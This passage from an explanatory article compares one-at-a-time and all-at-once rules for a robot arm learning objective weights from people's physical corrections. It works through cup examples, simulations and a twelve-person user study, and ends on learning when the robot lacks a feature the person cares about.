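        ξ_h = ξ_r bent in the direction of the push
        ΔΦ  = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)
        i   = the feature with the largest |ΔΦ_i|
        if |ΔΦ_i| ≥ m:                      # addition
            θ_i = θ_i + α × ΔΦ_i
            ξ_r = best trajectory from start to goal under θ
```

To make the robot learn about all the features at once, a builder would remove the step that picks one feature and update every weight. The rest of the loop is the same, so switching between the two rules takes little work.

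To set the scales, a builder could have a few people deliberately correct each feature, then adjust the scales until a typical correction changes its intended feature by about the same amount for every feature. This method uses the same arm and the same kind of push that the robot will have to interpret. It can't separate features that always change together, such as the distance from the laptop and the distance from the table's edge.

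The learning rate sets how far one push moves a weight, and a rate that is too high can cause problems even when the robot picks the right feature. In the cup example, a learning rate of 2 would move the weights from (0, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.5). The lowest path, which tilts the cup, would then score 0.97, while the low, level path would score 0.90. The robot would tilt the cup even though its weight on uprightness hadn't changed.

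The right learning rate also depends on how often the robot updates its weights. If the person keeps pressing for a second timestep and produces the same feature difference, the weight rises by 0.4 twice and ends at the same 0.8. A robot that updates more often therefore needs a lower rate, or a long push will change the weight much more than a short one of the same strength.

In one simulation with a single unknown weight, Losey and colleagues used a slower method to set the fast method's learning rate. The slower method tracked the probability that the weight was 1 rather than 0, starting from 10 percent. They chose the learning rate so that, after the first correction, the fast method's estimate of the weight equaled the slower method's probability. This works only when a builder can run the slower method, which takes too much computation with many features.

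A builder can also limit how far the weights may move. Bobu and colleagues restricted them to a bounded set and found that this made the robot's objective change more smoothly. In the cup example, a limit of 0.6 on the weight for closeness to the table would have kept the cup level even at a learning rate of 2, though only by 0.80 to 0.79. But someone who cares a lot about height may need a higher weight than the limit allows.

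The minimum change matters because some feature always changes most, however light the touch. A hand resting on the arm could change closeness to the table by 0.02 at every timestep. Without a minimum, the weight would move by 0.4 over 20 timesteps, as much as in the deliberate push. A minimum of 0.05 would block these small updates but still allow the update from the deliberate push.

*Learning from physical human-robot interaction with velocity-controlled instantaneous responses and update thresholds* (Xie, 2023) uses thresholds for a similar purpose. It adapts this kind of learning to an industrial arm without torque control and proposes an update rule that allows for forces people apply unintentionally.

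A minimum change also has drawbacks. A person who corrects the arm gently and gradually may never reach it, and would have to push harder than they want to before the robot learned anything. A feature with a stretched scale will pass the minimum more easily than others. The minimum also doesn't filter out large accidental changes, such as a cup tilting by 0.3 when the person only wanted to move it 0.2 closer to the table.

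## When should ignoring the smaller changes help?

Ignoring the smaller changes in a push helps when they are accidental. It hurts when the person intended them, or when the largest change is itself an accident, because the robot then ignores a change the person wanted. The calculations below weigh these cases against each other using the cup example, and are illustrations rather than published results.

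### One wrong weight and one accident

As before, the weights for (closeness to table, uprightness) start at (0, 0.5), the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the learning rate is 1. We measure how wrong the robot is by its squared weight error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each weight and its true value. This error starts at 0.5² + 0² = 0.25.

Each push raises closeness to the table by exactly 0.4. It also changes uprightness by a random amount e, which is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. About 68 percent of these accidental changes are smaller than s, and about 95 percent are smaller than twice s.

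All-at-once learning moves the weights to (0.4, 0.5 + e). The table weight is 0.1 too low, which adds 0.01 to the error, and the cup weight is off by e, which adds e². The average of e² is s², so the expected error is 0.01 + s², which is 0.05 when s is 0.2 and 0.17 when s is 0.4.

One-at-a-time learning has two possible outcomes. If e is smaller than 0.4 in either direction, the robot picks the table, the weights become (0.4, 0.5), and the error is 0.01. If e is larger than 0.4, the robot picks the cup, the weights become (0, 0.5 + e), and the error is 0.25 + e². When s is 0.2, the second outcome has a probability of 4.55 percent, and e² then averages about 0.23. When s is 0.4, the probability is 31.7 percent and the average is about 0.40. The expected errors are therefore

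s = 0.2: 0.9545 × 0.01 + 0.0455 × (0.25 + 0.23) ≈ 0.031

s = 0.4: 0.683 × 0.01 + 0.317 × (0.25 + 0.40) ≈ 0.21

| Standard deviation of the accident | Chance of picking the cup | Expected error, all-at-once | Expected error, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.21 |

One-at-a-time learning is better until s reaches about 0.27, roughly two-thirds of the intended change. Above that, all-at-once learning is better, even though it learns from every unintended change.

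Statisticians find a similar reversal when they estimate a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from noisy measurements. One method, hard thresholding, keeps the large measurements and sets the rest to zero. Another shrinks every measurement by the same proportion. Guo, Weng and Maleki (2022), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics*, simulated both on lists of 500 and 5,000 numbers. Hard thresholding had the smaller error when the noise was low, but shrinking did when the noise was high. The robot's rule differs a little from hard thresholding because it always keeps exactly one change, no matter how many are large.

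For the robot, shrinking every measurement is equivalent to all-at-once learning with a lower learning rate. With a rate of α, the expected error is (0.5 − 0.4α)² + α²s². When s is 0.4, the best rate is 0.625, which reduces the error from 0.17 to 0.125. One-at-a-time learning also improves with a lower rate, but its error only falls to about 0.17. When s is 0.2, the lowest errors are 0.050 for all-at-once and 0.027 for one-at-a-time. The reversal therefore remains even if a builder tunes each rule separately. A builder who expects large accidents would do better to lower the learning rate for all features than to restrict learning to one.

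### What a wrong pick costs

When the robot picks the wrong feature, it makes the same mistaken change as all-at-once learning and also discards the useful part of the push. Consider a weaker, clumsier push of (+0.2, −0.3) from the same starting weights:

| | New weights | Squared weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| All-at-once | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 |
| One-at-a-time | (0, 0.2) | 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 |

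The push improves the estimate when the robot updates all features at once, but makes it worse when the robot updates one at a time. If the robot had correctly picked the table as the feature to update, the weights would have been (0.2, 0.5) and the error only 0.09.

The robot wrongly picks the cup feature only when the accidental change in it is larger than the intended change in the table feature, so the cup weight moves further than the table weight would have.

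A condition from Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, tells a builder which pushes bring the weights closer to the truth. Let d be the list of gaps between the true weights and the robot's current ones, and let u be the update. The squared error falls when

‖u‖² < 2 d · u

where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared entries of u. In the cup example, d is (0.5, 0). A push of (x, y) therefore improves the estimate under all-at-once learning if x² + y² is less than x. With x at 0.4, uprightness can change by up to 0.49 before the push does more harm than good. Under one-at-a-time learning, the limit is 0.4, where the pick switches to the cup.

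An accident of 0.45 falls between the two limits. All-at-once learning reduces the error slightly, from 0.25 to 0.21, while one-at-a-time learning raises it to 0.45. When the accident is below 0.4, one-at-a-time learning always reduces the error to 0.01, while all-at-once learning leaves an error of 0.01 plus the square of the accident.

The squared error only roughly predicts what the arm does next. After the push of (+0.2, −0.3), all-at-once learning gives the table and the cup equal weights of 0.2. Their true weights are also equal, so the robot chooses the best path in the cup example, the low, level one. One-at-a-time learning leaves the table weight at 0, so the robot stays on the high path, with a regret of 0.15. Under all-at-once learning, the original push of (+0.4, −0.2) produced a smaller error, 0.05, but a worse path, the one that tips the cup. The path depended on the ratio between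 the weights, which the squared error does not measure directly.

### More features, more ways to be wrong

A robot with more features has more accidents that could exceed the intended change. With s at 0.2 and one feature that the person did not mean to change, the chance of a wrong pick is 4.6 percent. With ten such features and independent accidents, all ten must stay below 0.4 for the robot to pick correctly:

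1 − 0.9545¹⁰ ≈ 0.37

The robot now picks the wrong feature after 37 percent of pushes. This happens less often when the unintended changes tend to occur together, because the large ones then fall in the same pushes rather than in separate ones. If the unintended changes are this size and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the error rate is at most 37 percent. It can be much higher if pushes have a consistent side effect.

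Adding still more features raises the risk, but more and more slowly. Guo and colleagues point out that the largest of many random errors grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With s at 0.2, the largest unintended change in a typical push is about 0.37 for ten features and about 0.54 for a hundred. With a hundred features, the largest unintended change would still exceed an intended change of 0.4 in most pushes, so people would need to push much more precisely.

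Extra features hurt all-at-once learning even more, because every unintended feature change alters a weight. With ten extra features whose weights all start out correct, its expected error is 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.41. The robot started with an error of 0.25, so it would have done better to ignore the push. One-at-a-time learning changes at most one of those weights, and its expected error is about 0.19.

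Adding more extra features can undo the earlier reversal. With s at 0.4 and one extra feature, all-at-once learning was better. With three, the two rules have about the same error, 0.49 for all-at-once and 0.48 for one-at-a-time. With ten, one-at-a-time learning is much better, with an error of about 0.85 compared with 1.61, but both rules are far worse than no learning at all.

Optimisation researchers use a similar rule, usually called greedy coordinate descent, for problems with many parameters. At each step, it changes only the parameter with the largest entry in the gradient, the list of how strongly each parameter affects the result. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) explains that the rule works well when most parameters should end at zero, because it never changes most of those parameters. For a robot, the equivalent is having many features whose weights are already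 right.

In *High-Dimensional Private Empirical Risk Minimization by Greedy Coordinate Descent*, Mangold, Bellet and colleagues (2022) studied this rule with noise added to the gradients to hide individual people's data from anyone who sees the trained model. They proved that the greedy rule has error bounds that grow only with the logarithm of the number of parameters if the problem has a suitable structure, such as a few parameters that matter much more than the others. The bounds for earlier methods that update every parameter grow with the number of parameters or its square root.

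Their method adds one random error when choosing a parameter and a separate one when changing it, so an unlucky choice doesn't have to lead to a large change. The robot lacks this advantage because it uses a single push for both steps. The same error that makes it pick the wrong feature also determines how far that feature's weight moves.

### When the smaller change was intended

So far, only the table weight has been wrong. If both weights are wrong, a person may correct for both in one movement, and the smaller change is worth learning from. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the true weights are still (0.5, 0.5), the squared error starts at 0.5. A good push lowers the cup and levels it, giving a feature difference of (+0.4, +0.3).

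All-at-once learning moves the weights to (0.4, 0.3), with an error of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. One-at-a-time learning moves them to (0.4, 0), with an error of 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, and the person has to correct the robot again to teach it about the cup.

Mehta and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff, since the method filters out imprecise input but learns more slowly. The second correction also has to differ from the first. If the person repeated the same push, the robot would pick the table again and move its weight to 0.8, past the true value, while the cup weight stayed at 0. The error would rise to 0.34. A person who sees that the height is now nearly right would probably focus on the tilt, and a push of (+0.1, +0.3) would bring the weights to (0.4, 0.3).

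Even when both weights are wrong, one-at-a-time learning can do better if the person fixes height and tilt in separate movements. In the earlier example of a press and a twist that partly undid each other, all-at-once learning ended with an error of 0.13 and one-at-a-time learning with 0.05. Which rule is better therefore also depends on whether people correct both features together and how much they change features unintentionally.

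### A simulated person who pulls the cup too close

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee. The robot is a point moving in a plane from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Its three features are height above the table, distance from the person and path length. The weight on path length is fixed, as before. The true weights on the first two are (0.5, 0), so the person wants the coffee lower and doesn't care how close it comes to them. The robot starts with weights of (0, 0) on these two features.

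The first simulated person corrects the robot perfectly, guiding it back exactly to the path they want whenever it strays too far. The two rules gave identical results, and both reached the true weights. The calculations predict this, because a perfect correction in this task leaves the weight on distance from the person unchanged, so there is nothing to filter out. Only one weight was wrong, so this test could not show the slower learning of the one-at-a-time rule.

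The second is the simulated person described earlier, who makes random errors and tends to pull toward their own body. Over 100 runs, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer, partly because there was less unintended learning to undo.

This result confirms that the mechanism works when the robot has to replan and the person reacts to what it does, which the calculations leave out. But the conditions favor one-at-a-time learning, because the accidental changes affect only one weight, and that weight was already correct. Losey and colleagues don't report the size of the noise or the pull toward the body, so their result can't show where the advantage would end.

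The size of a consistent pull matters a lot. In the cup example with weights of (0, 0.5), suppose the person makes five identical small pushes that each raise closeness to the table by 0.1. The table below shows the squared error if every push also tilts the cup by the same amount and the person never corrects the tilt.

| Change in uprightness per push | All-at-once, after five pushes | One-at-a-time, after five pushes |
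|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | (0.5, 0.2), error 0.09 | (0.5, 0.5), error 0 |
| −0.12 | (0.5, −0.1), error 0.36 | (0, −0.1), error 0.61 |

Learning one feature at a time removes the problem completely when the side effect is the smaller one. With the larger one, the robot chooses the cup feature every time and never learns about the table. A simulation with one fixed bias can produce either result, depending on the size of that bias.

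A real person could also cross it during a single task. As the cup gets closer to the right height, the person needs to lower it less with each push, but the arm may still tilt just as much. A robot that picked the table feature at first could then switch to the cup feature. A person who stops once the height is good enough, as the simulated person does, avoids some of these late mistakes.

The direction of the bias is also a modeling choice. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) simulates a person who picks the waypoint furthest from its correct position and moves only that waypoint toward where it should be. This person ignores smaller errors elsewhere on the path but never drifts toward their own body. A rule that works well for people who do drift may work less well for this person.

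In later simulations, Mehta and colleagues tested both rules with different amounts of error. They used a robot arm that had to reach or avoid a cup and a plate, and a car that had to predict what the driver behind it would do. They added noise, a consistent bias or both to the best possible actions, sized as a percentage of the largest action. Their group at Virginia Tech, VT-Collab, published the averages with the code. The arm results are the average regret over 100 simulated people, and the car results are the average distance between the learned and true weights over 250. Lower is better for both.

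| Task and simulated error | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, no error | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Arm, 25% noise | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Arm, 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Car, no error | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Car, 10% noise | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Car, 50% noise and 50% bias | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The car results resemble the first calculation in that one-at-a-time learning has an advantage at low noise, which disappears when the errors are large. The arm results show the opposite pattern. With perfect input, all-at-once learning did slightly better, as it should when the person wants to change two weights at once, but the difference is small enough to be chance. With the largest errors, one-at-a-time learning had 43 percent less regret, and this difference is about three times its standard error, which is too large to be chance.

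The calculation for a single push would not have predicted the arm's result at high noise. This may be because the simulated person corrected the arm five times in a row. With all-at-once learning, every push adds errors to both weights. One-at-a-time learning adds each push's error to only one weight, and a later push can repair an earlier wrong choice of feature. The bias may also have favored one rule, since the tests at this noise level included bias and did not vary it separately from the noise.

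## Did people teach the robot better, and did they notice?

In simulation, which rule works better depends on how the simulated person pushes, so testing which works better in practice requires real people. Losey and colleagues compared the two rules with twelve people and a real robot arm. When both the height and angle of a cup needed correcting, the robot learned better weights under the one-at-a-time rule. When only the height needed correcting, the cup's angle ended closer to ideal under this rule, but its height ended further from ideal. People noticed that the robot made fewer mistakes, though they didn't feel they had taught it more successfully.

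### Twelve people and two tasks

The participants came from the UC Berkeley community and were 18 to 30 years old. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The robot was a JACO2, a seven-jointed arm made by Kinova. In both tasks, it took a cup from the participant and put it on a table.

In the one-feature task, only the weight on closeness to the table was wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high. In the two-feature task, the weight on the cup's orientation was also wrong, so the arm held the cup at the wrong angle as well. The robot also considered path length, but participants did not have to teach it that feature.

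Everyone did both tasks under both rules, for a total of four conditions. The researchers varied the order from person to person so that practice would not favor one rule. Before starting, each person practiced on a simpler task in which the arm carried a cup at an angle and they had to straighten it. This gave them some experience correcting the cup's angle, but none correcting its height.

Before each task, the researchers showed participants the arm's initial motion and the motion it should have made. They named the two features the robot could learn about, said which rule it was using, and explained how the two rules differed, so that participants would not spend the experiment working out how the robot learned. They did not tell participants how to teach or ask them to correct one feature at a time.

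### What the robot had learned by the end

To judge the final weights, Losey and colleagues measured how well those weights aligned with the true ones and computed the path the robot would plan with them from start to goal. This path shows how the arm would carry the next cup.

| At the end of the task | One-feature task | Two-feature task |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
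| Regret of the planned path | No advantage for one-at-a-time | One-at-a-time lower |
| Cup's orientation on the planned path | One-at-a-time closer to ideal | One-at-a-time closer to ideal |
| Cup's height on the planned path | One-at-a-time further from ideal (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time closer to ideal (p < 0.0001) |

The result for orientation comes from both tasks together (F(1,81) = 11.30, p < 0.01). An F value compares the difference between conditions with the random variation in the data, so a large value is unlikely to be due to chance. For alignment, the rule had a strong effect overall (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), but its size depended on the task (F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01). Nearly all of the advantage came from the two-feature task.

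On the one-feature task, the rule protected the weight that was already right but slowed the correction of the one that was wrong. Both effects can occur in the cup example, where the weights start at (0, 0.5) and should be (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the person presses down for four timesteps. The first three each give a feature difference of (+0.12, −0.04). In the fourth, the wrist turns more, and the difference is (+0.08, −0.10).

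All-at-once learning ends at (0.44, 0.28). One-at-a-time learning picks the table three times and the cup once, so it ends at (0.36, 0.40). Its weight for the cup is closer to the truth, but its weight for the table is 0.08 lower and further from the truth. Alignment is the sum of each learned weight multiplied by its true value, which is 0.36 for all-at-once and 0.38 for one-at-a-time. The study found the same pattern on this task, including the slightly higher alignment for one-at-a-time learning.

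All-at-once learning may also have done better on height because it did worse on orientation. A robot that puts too little weight on keeping the cup upright can lower the cup by tipping it.

The alignment measure is flawed because it keeps rising as the learned weights grow, even past their true values. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), a robot that has learned them exactly scores 0.50, while one that has overshot to (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.70. But overshooting probably doesn't explain the result on the two-feature task, because the planned path also came closer to ideal in both height and orientation.

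The abstract of the 2018 conference paper, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), suggests that people teaching one feature at a time "perform better, especially in tasks that require changing multiple features." Measured by the final weights as a whole, they did better only in the task with two features to change. Ngui and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as a reduction in unintended learning, which fits both tasks.

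### Fewer updates in the wrong direction

Losey and colleagues also counted how often an update moved a weight in the wrong direction. One-at-a-time learning made fewer such updates to the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and to the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02), with p < 0.0001 for each. This held on both tasks.

Part of this reduction follows from the rule itself, which allows one change per timestep instead of two. If half of all changes went the wrong way under either rule, one-at-a-time learning would still make half as many wrong changes, even if the robot picked the feature at random. The share of changes that went wrong would be a fairer measure than the number.

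The same applies to the distance the weights traveled during a task. One-at-a-time learning shortened it (F(1,81) = 26.82, p < 0.0001), but keeping only one of the changes shortens any step. For example, keeping only the +0.4 from a step of (+0.4, −0.2) reduces its length from 0.45 to 0.40. The distance was significantly shorter on the one-feature task, mainly because the cup weight moved less. The difference was not significant on the two-feature task, although the paper's discussion lists a shorter distance among the advantages of one-at-a-time learning there.

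The final weights are better evidence. A robot that merely made fewer updates would tend to learn less, and on the two-feature task its weights would have ended further from the true ones. The weights of the robot that learned one feature at a time ended closer, so it must have kept more of the useful changes, or people must have given it better corrections.

### The same effort and a similar motion

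Losey and colleagues expected one-at-a-time learning to save people effort, but they found no significant effect on the force people applied or the time they spent pushing. They also found no overall effect on the regret of the motion the arm actually made.

A robot can learn better weights without moving much better in the same run. Its actual motion includes the person's pushes, so someone who presses hard enough will lower the cup even if the robot learns nothing. The motion also includes the stretch before the first correction. If the robot learns something near the end of the path, it has little motion left to improve, and the full benefit would only show with the next cup.

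The two rules may still have produced different motions on each task. The effect of the rule on regret, and on height and orientation separately, depended significantly on the task. One rule could have done better on one task and worse on the other, leaving no difference on average. The researchers do not report which rule did better on which task.

The result for effort also doesn't show that the rules are equally tiring. In the simulation with a clumsy person, one-at-a-time learning cut the number of correction timesteps by about a third. A study of twelve people could miss a saving like that if people varied a lot. If each person contributes one average difference between the rules, the mean of those differences must be about 0.9 times their standard deviation for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect.

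### What people noticed

After each condition, participants rated ten statements on a seven-point scale. Losey and colleagues sorted the statements into four topics.

| Topic | What the statements asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the person had taught the robot to do the task | No significant difference |
| Correct updating | Whether the robot updated what the person wanted to change, wrongly updated what they did not, understood which aspects to change and how, or misinterpreted corrections | One-at-a-time better (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031) |
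| Need to undo | Whether the person had to undo corrections because the robot learned the wrong thing, made corrections only to fix the effects of earlier ones, or had to re-teach something the robot started off knowing well | One-at-a-time better (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01) |
| Ease of undoing | Whether it was difficult to undo a mistake, and whether it was easy to correct the robot again | No significant difference on either statement |

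The researchers combined the statements on a topic only if people answered them consistently. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when the answers agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.84 for correct updating and 0.93 for the need to undo, but only 0.66 for ease of undoing, so they analyzed the two statements about ease separately. People who saw the robot make few mistakes would also have had little basis for judging how easy mistakes were to undo.

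The differences in ratings were moderate. The F values imply that, after setting aside differences between people and tasks, the learning rule accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in ratings of correct updating and about 24 percent for the need to undo. By the same calculation, whether the robot learned at all accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in how well people felt understood in the earlier ten-person study. People can more easily tell whether a robot is learning from them than which of two ways it is learning.

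Participants could not see the weights, so they had to infer what the robot had learned from how the arm moved and how it resisted their hands. They may have noticed particular moments, such as the cup tipping after they had pressed it down, even if these made little difference to the average regret of the whole motion.

They may also have answered partly from what the researchers had told them. One statement they rated was about whether the robot had wrongly updated aspects of the task that they did not want to change. Someone who knows that the robot updates only one aspect at a time could expect fewer such errors before touching the arm. The number of wrong updates also fell, which suggests that the ratings reflect a real difference. The evidence would be stronger if the people who caused the most wrong updates also reported the most undoing, but Losey and colleagues compare only the averages.

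The paper concludes that participants "subjectively preferred" one-at-a-time learning, but none of the ten statements they rated was about which robot they liked better. The ratings support the narrower conclusion that people thought the one-at-a-time robot misread them less often.

### Why did it help when both weights were wrong?

The two-feature result is surprising, because a single push that accurately corrects both features favors all-at-once learning.

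Losey and colleagues suggest that learning one feature at a time becomes more useful as the task becomes more complex. This is reasonable, because a person with more to correct makes more corrections and has more chances to disturb something. But complexity alone doesn't favor either rule. If the cup starts out tilted, a push that happens to level it is helpful, and a robot that ignores this change learns more slowly. The study also had only one task of each kind, so some other difference between them could explain the result, such as the need to turn the cup as well as lower it.

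How people divide their corrections may matter more. In the table below, both weights start at 0 and have a true value of 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. The last two columns give the squared weight error, which starts at 0.50.

| How the person teaches | Feature differences | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate movement | (+0.4, +0.3) | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| One movement that barely levels the cup | (+0.4, +0.1) | 0.17 | 0.26 |
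| One movement that tilts the cup further | (+0.4, −0.1) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| A press and a twist that work against each other | (+0.4, −0.1), then (−0.1, +0.3) | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| A press and a twist that help each other | (+0.4, +0.1), then (+0.1, +0.3) | 0.01 | 0.05 |

One-at-a-time learning does better in two of these cases. In one, a person tries to fix everything in a single movement but makes the cup's angle worse. In the other, the person fixes height and angle separately, but each movement partly reverses the other. If the two movements reinforce each other instead, all-at-once learning does better, even though the person made the corrections separately.

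Opposing movements would also explain why the result for height changed between the tasks. On the one-feature task, the person mainly had to press down. With all-at-once learning, the press could wrongly change the cup weight, but it still taught the robot about height. On the two-feature task, the person also had to turn the cup. If the turn lifted the arm a little, all-at-once learning would lower the table weight again, while one-at-a-time learning would usually leave it unchanged. All-at-once learning would then lose its advantage on height, as it did in the study.

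It is less clear why people would have split their corrections. They may have done so under both rules, because it is hard to press and twist a seven-jointed arm accurately with one grip. In that case, the robot's rule alone could explain the result. But the researchers had told participants how each rule worked. Someone who knows that the robot learns one thing at a time has a good reason to fix the height and then the angle, while someone who knows it learns everything at once may try to fix both together. Part of the advantage could then come from better teaching.

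Other experiments support the idea that what people know about a learner changes how they teach it. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices taught skills to a motorized pendulum, and those who received a score for their demonstrations gave better ones. A score helps more directly than a description of a learning rule, so a description may have a smaller effect. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) starts from a similar idea, that people with a more accurate picture of what a robot has already learned will be better at teaching it to get through a maze.

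People may have pushed differently under the two rules, as the course of the learning suggests. Losey and colleagues found that on the two-feature task, alignment with the true weights dipped partway through all-at-once learning but stayed more consistent under one-at-a-time learning. They attribute the dip to people accidentally teaching the wrong thing and then undoing it.

If the two true weights were equal, one-at-a-time learning could not have prevented this dip by filtering the same pushes. A push lowers the alignment under all-at-once learning only if its harmful change is larger than its helpful one, and one-at-a-time learning would then keep only the harmful change. For example, a push of (+0.2, −0.3) lowers the alignment by 0.05 under all-at-once learning and by 0.15 under one-at-a-time learning.

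The pushes themselves would therefore have to differ. People might have pushed more carefully because they knew the rule. Or the all-at-once robot might have made an early mistake and replanned badly, giving people new problems to fix. The argument is weaker if the true weight on the cup was much larger than the weight on the table. A small tilt could then outweigh a larger change in height, and ignoring the tilt would be enough to prevent the dip.

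The disadvantage of one-at-a-time learning is also smaller than a single push suggests, because the robot picks a feature again at every timestep. Suppose both weights are 0.5 too low, and the person's movement changes each feature by a quarter of the remaining gap in its weight. All-at-once learning reduces both gaps to about 0.16 after four timesteps. One-at-a-time learning alternates between the features and reaches the same gaps after eight. The person has to push for longer, but the robot still learns about both features. This could explain why one-at-a-time learning did no worse on the two-feature task, but something else must explain why it did better.

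Separate movements with opposing side effects best explain the results, because they account for both the better weights on the two-feature task and the reversal on height. The study cannot show how much people's knowledge of the rule contributed, because each rule always came with its own description. A follow-up could tell only half the participants how the robot learns. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly varies what people are told. Twelve people corrected an arm carrying a mug, and the paper compares three ways of asking them for feedback, one of which named the feature the robot had not learned properly.

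### How far the results apply

The number of people matters more than the number of runs, because two runs by the same person give less information about people in general than one run each by two people. Twelve people in four conditions make 48 sets of ratings, which matches the 33 in F(1,33) after subtracting one for the overall average, eleven for differences between people and three for the conditions. The 81 in the tests of learning and motion would match 96 runs, or two per person in each condition, after the same subtraction.

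Losey and colleagues allowed for some people being better teachers than others, but the degrees of freedom suggest that they did not allow for some people benefiting more from one of the rules. If people differ in this way, the p-values are too small. A more cautious test would average each person's results for each rule and compare the twelve differences, which leaves 11 degrees of freedom. If the F values stayed the same, the p-value for alignment would still be well below 0.001, but the p-value for ratings of correct updating would rise from 0.031 to about 0.045. The F values could also change, since the test would compare the effect with a different kind of variation. Mehta and colleagues tested their objective results at the participant level in a later study, also of twelve people.

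The researchers list fourteen measures of learning, motion and effort. If the rules made no difference and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be about 51 percent. Their correction for multiple comparisons accounts for comparing the four conditions on one measure, but not for the number of measures.

The main results remain significant at a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by fourteen gives about 0.0036, and the p-values for final alignment, wrong updates, the cup's orientation and its height are all below that. The survey has five separate tests, so its threshold would be 0.01. The rating for the need to undo meets it, with a p-value of about 0.003, but the rating for correct updating does not. Several of the measures also come from the same learned weights, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

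The 2018 study had twelve participants, which is common for this kind of experiment, although Wang and colleagues had sixty people correct a robot. The narrow range of participants is a bigger limitation than their number. Nearly all were young people with technical backgrounds, who may adapt more easily than most to a learning rule that someone has explained to them. Bajcsy and colleagues note that people have difficulty guiding a complex and possibly unfamiliar robot by hand. Someone who uses the same robot arm every day might make fewer accidental changes, and would then benefit less from a rule that ignores them.

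The robot had only two weights to learn, which made choosing between features as easy as possible. Losey and colleagues chose height and orientation because people can quickly understand them and see how to correct them. They acknowledge that real tasks will involve more features, some of them less intuitive. A feature that nobody can see, such as how close one of the arm's joints is to the end of its range, is much harder to correct, and a person could change it with every push without knowing.

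Participants also taught the robot a goal that the researchers had chosen. This let the researchers calculate regret and alignment, which require a known set of true weights. But it also meant that participants had just watched the motion they were supposed to produce. At home, a person may have only a rough idea of how low a cup should travel, and may see a slight tilt and decide it is fine. That person would have scored poorly as a teacher in the study, even if the robot had learned exactly what they wanted.

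## What if the person meant a feature the robot does not have?

The twelve people who compared the two rules only had to correct features the robot already had. At home, a person may care about something the designer left out. In that case, the one-at-a-time rule still updates whichever known feature changed most.

Suppose a robot has features for closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, but none for distance from a laptop. Its weights are (0, 0.5), and its path carries the cup over an open laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, and their hand also presses it down a little, which raises closeness to the table by 0.2. The sideways movement doesn't affect any feature the robot has, so both learning rules respond only to the change in height and move the weights to (0.2, 0.5).

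The cup still passes over the laptop, so the person pushes again. If every push has the same side effect, four pushes bring the weights to (0.8, 0.5). Among the four paths in the cup example, the robot now takes the lowest one, which tilts the cup and brings the coffee closer to the laptop the person was trying to protect. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.05 would not have helped, because each accidental change was four times that size.

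*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure when a person pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from her body, but it detects that the arm also moved nearer the table, so it learns to carry things lower.

### Measuring how well the known features explain a push

Their remedy uses the same comparison of forces as the later method of Lourenço and colleagues. The robot compares the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amounts. A large difference between the two suggests the person wanted something those features don't capture.

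To turn this gap into a number, the robot models how likely a person is to choose a push that takes more effort than necessary:

P(u | β) ∝ β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques, k is the number of torques (seven for a seven-jointed arm), and λ sets how much people mind effort. If β is large, people nearly always choose a push close to the easiest one. If β is near zero, they often waste effort. The robot's confidence is the value of β that makes the actual push most likely:

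**β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))**

The less effort the push wasted, the higher the confidence.

The number has no natural scale, so the robot compares it with the confidence values of recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The comparison gives p, the probability that a known feature explains the push. Bobu and colleagues show in their longer 2020 paper that the value of λ doesn't matter as long as the robot uses the same one for the recorded pushes and the new ones.

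The robot then shrinks its update. For a robot with one known feature, the rule is

θ′ = θ + α c ΔΦ

c = p·exp(θ′ΔΦ) / [p·exp(θ′ΔΦ) + (1 − p)·√(ν/π)·exp(−νΔΦ²)]

The fraction c ranges from 0, when p is 0 and the robot learns nothing, to 1, when p is 1 and the robot makes the full all-at-once update. For values of p in between, c also depends on the size of the feature change, because the robot treats the effects of an unexplained push as random noise around zero, with a spread set by ν. The new weight θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically. (Bobu and colleagues write features as costs to minimize, which reverses some of the signs.) Later comparisons call this method MOF.

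### Three pushes with different confidence

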